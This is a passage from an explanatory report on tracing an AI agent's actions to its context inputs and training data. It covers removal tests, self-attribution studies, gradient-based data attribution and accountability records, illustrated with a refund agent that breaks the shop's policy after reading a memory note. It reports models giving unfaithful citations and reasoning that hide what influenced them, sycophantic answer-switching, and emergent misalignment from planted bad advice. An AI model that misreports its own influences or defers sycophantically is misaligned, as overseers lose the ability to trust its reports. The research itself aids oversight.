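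Someone must first decide which absent records to consider. Meliou and colleagues assume that the user already has a list of candidates. *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation* (2017) points out that the explanation would be infinite without a limit on what might be missing. Even with a limit, the explanation can be far too long. In an example from *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (2020), a user asks why a search of Airbnb listings found no shared rooms. The method in *PUG* (2018) lists every way the query could have found one and why each failed, which gives 2,160 failures.

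An agent also leaves many things undone, such as phoning the customer or checking the weather. Halpern and Pearl discuss a hospital with 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so their failures to act also count as causes if the causal model includes them. Leaving them out is sensible, but only because of a prior judgement about who was supposed to act.

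The shop could make that judgement in advance by writing a procedure that requires agents to check the refund history. An auditor could then tell from the log whether the agent had skipped a required check. To find out whether the check would have prevented the mistake, the auditor should make the agent perform the lookup under the conditions of that day rather than paste in the right answer, because the lookup would have failed if the refund database was offline at the time.

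### Where the auditor has to choose

More testing or better logs could resolve several of these cases. Deleting inputs in groups can reveal the effect of duplicate notes, and a record of opened files can show whether the agent read the email. Whether the agent drew on the guide or its training is also partly a factual question, but answering it would require evidence about how the model produced its output in addition to further deletions.

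More reruns wouldn't settle the disagreement over the duplicate notes, because the auditor already knows the refund rate for every combination of the two. Each note scores 0, 0.35 or 1/2, depending on the definition of influence, so the auditor has to choose a definition that suits the decision.

A developer who wants to prevent the refunds needs the smallest set of changes that would do so, which here is deleting both notes. If two vendors supplied the same false record and have agreed to share the loss, they need shares that add up to the full loss, which Shapley values provide, though courts have their own tests for such cases. Degree of responsibility is more useful for planning backups. Chockler and Halpern note that if no component has a degree above 1/3 for a successful outcome, the system can withstand any two failures at once.

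The shop may not know who will use its records, so it could save the refund rate for every combination of inputs it tests, as well as any scores it calculates. A later auditor could then apply a different definition of influence, even if the vendor had withdrawn the model and nobody could run the agent again.

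## What the model itself says it relied on

If nobody can rerun the shop's agent, an auditor may have to depend on the agent's own account of which inputs it relied on, called self-attribution. This could be a citation, the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, or a closing line that names the inputs behind the action. Each takes little extra output, and anyone can read it. However, the same neural network that took the action also writes the account, so the shop needs to know how often it matches what happens when those inputs are removed.

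Agents often don't explain what they relied on unless someone asks. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open models conflicting instructions from two legitimate sources. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to deploy an application, but a saved memory names an old server and the company's written procedure requires a new one. In 98.8% of the runs where an agent acted through a tool call, it wrote no text alongside the call. In 89% of all 1,383 runs, the agent gave the user no hint of the conflict. A harness could require an explanation with every tool call, but the explanation might be wrong.

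### Citations

A citation normally means that a source supports an answer, but the model may have produced the answer without relying on that source. An answer can also depend on a source that doesn't support it.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) includes two questions that show the difference between an input that supports an answer and one that the answer depends on. When asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, the model answered 32 every time, even with no help. If the rules had been in its context, they would have supported the answer, but the answer wouldn't have depended on them. When asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, the model correctly answered Bobby Ewing four times out of four on its own, but it answered J.R. Ewing when a user guessed that. The second answer depended on the guess, even though the guess was no evidence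 for it, and the model named no source in its closing line.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had not relied on the source it cited. The paper calls this post-rationalisation, because the model reaches an answer and then attaches a source that seems to fit.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with better controls. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five numbered passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about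 Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original.

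The answer about Ledger can't have depended on the altered plot summary, because the model gave the same answer before the change. But the experiment doesn't show that the answer depended on the Ledger article either, since the model may have known it from training. Testing this would require removing the article.

### Comparing statements with removal tests

Zhou and colleagues used removal to check self-attribution directly. They gave models a question together with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's guess. An instruction told the model to end with a line starting "RELIED ON:" and to name any supplied information that its answer depended on, or write "none". They then removed the information and asked the question four more times. The rule for judging influence was:

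| Answer with the information | Answers without it that still match it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the information | 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential |
| Matches the information | 2 of 4 | Not scored |
| Matches the information | 3 or 4 of 4 | Not influential |
| Doesn't match it | Any number | Not influential |

This method gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a leave-one-out score measures the size of the effect. It would also classify the shop's policy as having no influence, because the refund went against the policy. Like leave-one-out, it would miss duplicate memory notes.

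A model can omit an influential input or credit one that made no difference. Balanced accuracy gives these errors equal weight by averaging the share of influential inputs that the model credits and the share of non-influential inputs that it doesn't credit. A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the input, never credits it or chooses at random.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a user's suggested answer. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Six of them show the range:

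| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, disclosed them more often but also credited many suggestions that hadn't influenced them. When the closing line omitted an influential suggestion, the rest of the reply rarely disclosed it either.

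Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. Even on the questions about misconceptions, at most 11.8% of wrong suggestions were influential. Most closing lines that read "none" were therefore correct, but they were least reliable in the cases an auditor would care about.

A model's accuracy with one kind of input may also be a poor guide to its accuracy with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of influential user suggestions but 92% of influential answer keys in its system prompt.

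### Training a model to report dependence

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called CREDIT (Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training). It has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model answers training questions that come with extra information, writing its reasoning, an answer and a closing line.
2. **Measure.** The removal test labels the information as influential or not, and drops the unclear cases.
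3. **Relabel.** A program replaces only the closing line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line says "none".
4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on its own responses with the corrected closing lines.

No human has to label anything. The training used four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

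On a test set of 105 questions with user suggestions, CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from a range of 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set that the frontier models answered, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, while the best frontier model scored 0.66. The frontier models received the instruction but no special training, so the comparison shows that training helps but doesn't show that small models are generally better at this.

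A much simpler rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, also does well. It scores 0.76 to 0.89 because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it has influenced them. But users can already see whether the answer matches their suggestion, so a better test is to look only at matching answers. The simple rule scores 0.50 on these, while the CREDIT models score between 0.67 and 0.82. The models' statements therefore contain information that a user couldn't get by comparing the answer with the suggestion.

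One of the trained models, Qwen3-8B, still made an error in 339 of 2,121 responses, or about one in six, across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. Annotators examined 50 false credits and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false credits, the model would have given the same answer anyway. In 32 of the omissions, it presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

Qwen3-8B did particularly badly on notes in the system prompt, which its training hadn't included. It failed to credit 72% of the influential ones. This matters for the refund case because a harness may put memory notes in the system prompt. Training on too few kinds of input can also reduce accuracy on the others. After training on user suggestions alone, the model's balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user's suggestion or nothing.

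The tests mostly used questions with short answers, and none required a model to carry out a task like issuing a refund. To use CREDIT, a shop would need to build training examples from its own agent's actions and inputs.

Zhou and colleagues also tried training the reasoning instead of the closing line. In each example where the user's suggestion had influenced the answer, they added a sentence to the reasoning acknowledging that influence. After training, Qwen3-8B's reasoning identified influential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its closing line stayed at 0.50. Many of the training examples still ended with "none", which could have taught the model to write that. They therefore repeated the training with the closing line excluded from the text the model learned to reproduce, and the line still scored 0.50.

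*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. The researchers trained models to predict whether a word or phrase added to a question had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but still struggled to mention the influence when they explained their decisions. Rewarding the models for mentioning the addition if and only if it had changed their decision raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as high as 0.66. A model may therefore need separate training to report an influence that it can already identify.

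### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so an auditor might look there for the inputs that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning when the answer changes. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that influential hints appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

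More recent results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and leaked answers. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. These rates also depend on how acknowledgements are identified. When Young applied three automated methods to the same responses, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

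The final answer a user sees is less informative than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, searched 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading hint for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Keyword searches are crude because they miss paraphrases and can match unrelated uses of a word like "pattern". Still, an auditor who keeps only the final answers will probably lose much of the evidence. Some operators can't keep the full reasoning because they receive only a summary of it, as with Codex.

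These tests mostly put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the user's views, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

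All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated those views directly. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models but widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed information from the user's message less often.

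In the refund case, the memory note didn't come from the customer and only implied that the agent should issue refunds. If the same pattern holds for memory, the agent's reasoning may be especially likely to leave the note out.

### What a self-report can add

Even an imperfect explanation can be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict how it would answer related questions. This held for every model tested, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-reports also take much less compute than removal tests. Testing 30 inputs four times each takes 120 extra runs for a single action, while a closing line stating what the agent relied on takes none.

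A model may have no special insight into its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which changes to a prompt would alter their responses. In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

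Training made the model considerably better at predicting its own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted that behaviour just as well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no evidence that models draw on private knowledge of their own workings. An auditor may learn as much by giving the log to another capable model as by asking the agent.

Self-reports can also mislead in ways that are hard to notice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models may give coherent but false explanations because they tend to tell users what they want to hear or invent facts. In one error that Zhou and colleagues examined, a model accepted a wrong suggestion that cough medicines treat allergies, and its reasoning justified this by saying that allergies can cause a dry cough. *From Plausible to Actionable* also warns that asking for an explanation can make a model's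 answers worse, so the shop should check whether adding a closing line changes the agent's decisions.

Models are also poor at predicting whether missing information would change their answers. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that handle images and text by giving them only part of the available information. For example, a model had to name a film's genres from either its poster or its plot summary, and predict whether seeing the other would change its answer. On the film task, restoring the missing item changed the answer in 70.1% of cases in the median test. The median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on each of the four tasks. An agent may therefore report that it had enough information to decide on a refund when the refund history would have changed its decision.

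Removal tests can show how far to trust these reports. The shop could test a sample of past refunds and measure how often the agent's statements were right for each kind of input. It could then rely on statements about customer messages, for example, but keep testing those about memory notes. It should repeat the tests after any change to the model, using examples that were not part of its training. Zhou and colleagues warn that labels used to teach a model to disclose influence could also teach it to hide influence.

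For a single action, checking an input that the agent named is much easier than finding one it left out. If the agent credits the tracking result, the shop can remove that result and see whether the refunds continue. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one extra answer without the suggestion nearly always gave the same verdict as four. But if the agent writes "none" in its closing line, the shop has to test every input, and sometimes groups of inputs, to be confident that the agent left nothing out.

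Even a correct "none" covers only the context, and leaves out whatever the model learned in training.

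## Training data as an input to every action

Deleting the memory note shows that the refund depended on it, but not why a note about ratings led the agent to give money away. A different model might read the same note and still apply the 14-day rule. The difference comes from training, which a log of the context doesn't record.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause that are relevant here, triggering and structuring. A triggering cause is an event or condition that an effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever made the triggering cause produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because without them the cursor wouldn't respond to the mouse.

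The memory note was a triggering cause of the refund. The structuring causes include the training that made the model more likely to issue refunds after reading such a note. The shop can delete the note, but the agent may respond the same way to the next note about ratings. Preventing that response in general requires changing the model, which usually only its developer can do.

All of the training data helped set the model's weights, so an auditor needs to know which part of the data made the model learn to respond to the note rather than ignore it.

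### Training the model again

The most direct way to test whether some of the training data influenced an action is to retrain the model without that data and give both models the same context. If the original model issues a refund in 80% of runs and the retrained model does so in 20%, the removed data accounts for most of the original model's refunds.

Training a large model is expensive, so researchers mostly run this test on small models or repeat only the fine-tuning. Two training runs on the same data also differ by chance, for example because they process the examples in a different order. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 12 models for each set of examples they removed.

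As with the duplicate memory notes, removing one of a thousand similar customer-service transcripts may change almost nothing, so retraining without groups of examples is more informative. Attribution methods help people choose the groups by estimating what retraining would show.

### Estimating the result from gradients

Three standard methods use gradients. A model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts that text, so a lower loss means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how much the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own.

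Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate what would happen if one training example z counted slightly more in training. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on z.
2. Multiply it by −H⁻¹ to estimate how the trained weights would shift. H, the Hessian, describes how the total loss curves around those weights.
3. Multiply the shift by the gradient of the loss on the output in question, such as the refund call.

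The result is

**influence = −∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)**

Suppose a model has a single parameter, with gradients of −2 for the training example and −3 for the refund, and a curvature of 4. The influence is −1.5. Adding 0.01 to the example's weight in training would lower the loss on the refund by 0.015, making the refund about 1.5% more likely. Removing one example out of 5,900 reduces its weight by only 1/5,900, so the estimated effect would be tiny.

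The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the change is small. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, H would have more than two billion billion entries, so practical versions such as EK-FAC approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

TracIn, from 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. When the model takes a small training step on z, its loss on the output falls by roughly the learning rate times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

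**TracIn = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(output; θₜ)**

Here θₜ denotes the weights at checkpoint t and ηₜ the learning rate. A positive total means learning z made the output more likely. The total estimates z's effect during training, which can differ from the effect of retraining without z. If the model would have learned the same thing from a later document, retraining without z might change nothing, but z would still get a positive TracIn score.

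TRAK, from 2023, approximates the results of retraining on many different subsets of the data. It treats the network as a much simpler linear model, for which the effect of removing an example has a known formula. To make this affordable, it compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand with a random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. In simplified form, the score is

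**TRAK = φ(output)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)**

where φ is a compressed gradient, Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for z. The middle term does a similar job to the inverse Hessian. The last gives less weight to examples the model already finds easy. TRAK then averages the results over several trained models.

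Text matching can link an output to training data without using gradients. OLMoTrace, for example, finds stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this as verbatim attribution. A match shows where the model could have picked up the wording, but not that the output would have been different without the document. Text matching is also of little use for many agent actions. A refund call contains an order number and a few common words, and a phrase such as "9 days late" may appear in thousands of documents.

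### A planted behaviour in BehaviorTrace

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models that learn from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces much of its own training material by writing responses, called rollouts, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (October 2026), Nautiyal used software called BehaviorTrace to test whether attribution could find the rollouts responsible for a behaviour whose cause was known.

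Nautiyal first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" in a prompt to "QZXBT" in the response, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 of those steps, about half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good method should find the rollouts that earned the bonus.

Nautiyal had checked the bonus in a closely matched earlier setup, where it applied throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of "QZXBT" responses by 15 to 35 percentage points across three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

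The main experiment also had three runs, which differed only in their random seeds:

| Test | Chance | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding boosted rollouts: best targeted method | about 0.09 | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Finding boosted rollouts: gradient size alone | about 0.09 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Comparing individual rollouts: gradient direction | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
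| Comparing individual rollouts: gradient size | 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Similarity of the "QZXBT" gradient to the target | 0 | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |

In the first two rows, the targeted methods' scores look good on their own but not beside those of a ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of rollouts written for the same prompt, and the model learns only when those rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so the steps that contained boosted rollouts tended to have large gradients. Nautiyal also stored just one gradient per step in this test. Among rollouts from the steps that had trained the model, every method did about as well as random guessing, so the methods identified when the model was learning but not which rollouts taught it the behaviour.

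The next two rows come from a test with a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs hadn't kept the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal generated new ones from a saved checkpoint. By then, more than 80% of responses contained "QZXBT", so responses without it were unusual for the model. Ranking responses by their probability under the model therefore worked at least as well as any gradient method. After a correction for this, gradient direction was at chance for seed 0 and above it for the other two seeds, while gradient size failed on seed 1. On a new batch of rollouts from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

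An auditor who ran this test once could have reached either conclusion. The usual confidence interval wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it doesn't include the variation between batches or between training runs.

The last row compares the gradient for the "QZXBT" token with a target built from the model's real responses, and its signal held for all three seeds. When Nautiyal instead built the target by placing the word at the start of an artificial reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. Scoring particular words may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, because a few important tokens make up only a small part of a whole response's gradient.

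This small study covered one model, one algorithm and one strange word, which a simple text search would also have found. It shows that a developer should compare any attribution method with gradient size and repeat the test before trusting the result, but it doesn't show that attribution fails in larger models.

### Causes that stand out from the rest of the data

Attribution can work well when the responsible examples are distinctive. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before its developers trained it on preference data, which pairs an accepted response with a rejected one. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

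Their method compares patterns of activity inside the model:

1. Take a harmful prompt that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. Feed both responses to the earlier model and subtract its average internal activity for the refusal from that for the compliant response.
2. Average these differences over 150 prompts to get one direction, called a probe, that represents the change in behaviour.
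3. For each training pair, subtract the activity for the rejected response from that for the accepted one.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences point in the same direction as the probe.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, while swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives some theoretical support for simple probe methods by showing that they approximate a form of influence function.

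Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared several methods on a planted cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

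| How they chose the examples | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

Reading the examples worked best because the bad advice was easy to recognise. Influence functions removed slightly more of the risky advice than the method based on internal activity, but left about twice as much misalignment. Counting the planted examples a method finds is therefore an incomplete test of whether it finds the ones that contribute most to misalignment.

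Li and colleagues planted harmful examples in ordinary training data and ranked them with a method based on internal representations. At least 99% of the method's ten top-ranked examples were harmful on each of three models, compared with at most 3.5% for standard influence functions. Here too, the planted examples closely resembled the behaviour they caused. Resemblance is less helpful to an auditor investigating an unjustified refund if nothing in the training data looks like one.

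### Causes spread through the data

Paulo and colleagues examined whether some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% that influence functions ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%.

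The ranking is clearly informative, but deleting the top-ranked examples leaves most of the misalignment. A random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as the full set, so the examples are largely interchangeable, like the duplicate notes. The ranking also worked best on the model that produced it, so a developer would have to calculate new scores for each model.

Emergent misalignment may also depend on much earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns of activity, called features, that became stronger when four open models were fine-tuned on bad advice. Some of these features corresponded to personas, such as an assistant freed from its restrictions. Strengthening one persona feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most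 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

The features existed before fine-tuning, so Vetter and colleagues searched for their origins in a million web documents. They used an open collection because the models' developers haven't published their training data. The documents that activated the features most included stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, even after a language model had reformatted them as questions and answers. But fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes produced misalignment rates of up to about 11%.

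Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. A document can strongly activate a feature without having helped create it, and the test documents may never have been in the models' training data. Showing that such documents helped create a feature would require repeating the earlier training with and without them.

The sources of sycophancy in training data can be even more diffuse. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yet a user corrected a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false correction.

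Removing the 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest did little to reduce the sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce it, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the data without solving the problem.

Blank and colleagues found that the cause was a pattern across much of the data, not a set of individual examples. In that part of the data, a large model had written every accepted response and a small model every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and the trained model learned the difference even from responses on unrelated subjects. Training on that part of the data produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the accepted and rejected labels were reversed.

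Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with more ordinary behaviours. They scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their influence on seven of them, including political leaning, bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% was no better than removing examples at random, except for refusals. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the data didn't reduce how often the model used it. Several of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone.

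Their best guess is that the model had already learned many of these habits, and fine-tuning mainly made it act consistently as an assistant. If so, they were searching the wrong stage of training. They used a scaled-down version of fine-tuning with 1% of the usual data, so the full process may give different results.

### Recording provenance during training

Most attribution methods begin after training, when the developer may no longer have the data or the checkpoints. Two recent systems record information during training.

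Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, teach a model to name the dataset behind its response. They give each dataset a tag and train on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary prompt and response. The other has a special debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. The training objective is

**total loss = standard loss + β × debug loss**

where β sets how much the tagged version counts. The finished model answers normally, but adds a tag when a developer includes the marker.

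In DebugLM's tests with five datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models identified the correct dataset for about 96% of test questions. A keyword search was correct for 57–58% and failed completely on one dataset with very short answers. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier did slightly better than DebugLM, at 98–99%.

The classifier identified the dataset without having written the responses, so it must have relied on the text, and DebugLM may be doing much the same. The tests check whether a tag matches the dataset that a question came from, not whether the response would change if the developer retrained without that dataset. A tag is therefore a self-attribution, and a developer should test it by removal, like any other. A tag would also be hard to interpret if the decision to issue a refund drew on several datasets.

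Nautiyal's *Traceprop* (2026) instead saves the gradients that training already computes. The software compresses each example's gradient with random projections and stores it with the example's source file and row. It also collects the statistics needed to approximate the Hessian. A developer can later score the examples against a new output without going through the training data again.

This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.7% for the best alternative. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. To check the scores, Nautiyal repeatedly retrained a very small model on random parts of its data and compared its behaviour with what the scores predicted. The correlation was 0.64, about the same as for the alternative.

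On a pre-trained model with 160 million parameters, no method produced a clear signal, probably because the model depended so little on any one fine-tuning example. Gradient attribution was no better than gradient size at finding mislabelled examples. Traceprop obtains the scores with much less computation and ties them to identifiable records, but it doesn't make the underlying estimates more accurate.

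### When the question has an answer

An agent's behaviour can be traced to specific training data when a limited set of examples caused it and the rest of the data wouldn't have produced it anyway. Tracing is easier if those examples resemble the behaviour. Examples planted to test a tracing method usually meet these conditions, so finding them is weak evidence that the method can explain ordinary behaviour.

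Even if the cause is spread across many training examples, every method will still produce a ranking, because it gives every example a score. The developer can test the ranking by retraining the model without the top examples and comparing it with a model retrained without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. If the two models do not differ, the ranking may be wrong, or there may be no small set of examples that caused the behavior.

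Tracing behavior to a group of training examples, rather than to a single one, may then give a useful answer. In the sycophancy study, the important fact was which model had written each response. Goodfire achieved its largest reduction, 84%, by removing all the data from four of the 20 models that had written responses. Ordinary data lineage can record exactly which model generated each example, without gradients.

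The refund agent's developer could first find the training stage where the behaviour appeared by giving the checkpoint from each stage the same context, with and without the memory note, and measuring the refund rate. If the note starts to affect the refund rate only after fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts, the developer can remove groups of transcripts and repeat that stage. The shop would need the vendor's help because it has neither the checkpoints nor the data.

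If the earliest usable checkpoint already responds to such notes, the cause probably lies in pre-training. A removal test there would take far more compute, and the influence might be spread across too many documents to remove. The developer could still train the model to follow the refund policy regardless of what its notes contain, even without knowing which documents made ratings affect its actions.

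## Accountability: records that let someone answer for an action

The shop may have to explain the refund long before anyone works out which training data made its agent respond to ratings. Another customer whose parcel was 9 days late might ask why they got no refund, or an accountant might ask who authorised the payment. Someone at the shop has to be able to answer, which is the main reason to record an agent's inputs.

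### Why an answer needs a record

Singh and colleagues define accountability as working out who was responsible for an event, who owes an explanation for it, and to whom. Only people and organisations can be accountable in this sense, so the shop answers for its agent. Ojewale and colleagues add that somebody must be able to question those responsible, and that consequences must be possible. Auditability is narrower, because a system can leave enough evidence for an audit even if nobody has to answer for what the auditor finds.

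The argument for recording inputs has three steps:

1. To answer for a decision, someone has to reconstruct it.
2. Reconstructing a decision requires its inputs.
3. Inputs can change or disappear, so the organisation has to record them when the agent acts.

Not every kind of answer requires knowing why the agent acted. The shop could apologise and pay compensation without knowing this, but it would need to know it to tell the accountant whether the refund broke the rules.

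The second step holds, but it supports less than people sometimes conclude from it. To check the refund against the 14-day rule, the accountant needs the policy and the tracking result as evidence, though neither caused the refund. The accountant needs to know what the refund depended on only to stop it from happening again.

Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding whether an action followed a rule requires information that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide it from the log, however many events the log lists. For example, if the log shows that the agent looked up the parcel but not what the lookup returned, nobody can tell from the log whether the parcel was late enough.

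The third step is the strongest, because agents overwrite their memory notes, carriers update their tracking pages and shops revise their policies. Nian and colleagues tested what an auditor could recover without logs. Their technique uses secret keys to bias each agent's choice of words slightly, so that someone with the keys can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, it named the right one only 22–24% of the time, although other methods managed 4% at most. The technique identifies which agent wrote a text but not what that agent had read, and someone has to set it up before the run.

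### Following data between organisations

Singh and colleagues appear to have been the first to set out the argument in full, in their 2018 proposal for decision provenance. The records they proposed would cover a decision's inputs, the organisations involved and the decision's later effects.

They were more concerned with how systems feed into each other than with how one model reaches its output. In one of their examples, a sensor reading goes into a predictive model, whose output goes into a database, then into a second model that triggers an action. A different company may run each part. If the sensor is faulty, the people affected may have no way of finding out. Data can also become separated from its conditions of use, so a company might receive personal data without learning that it isn't allowed to use the data for advertising.

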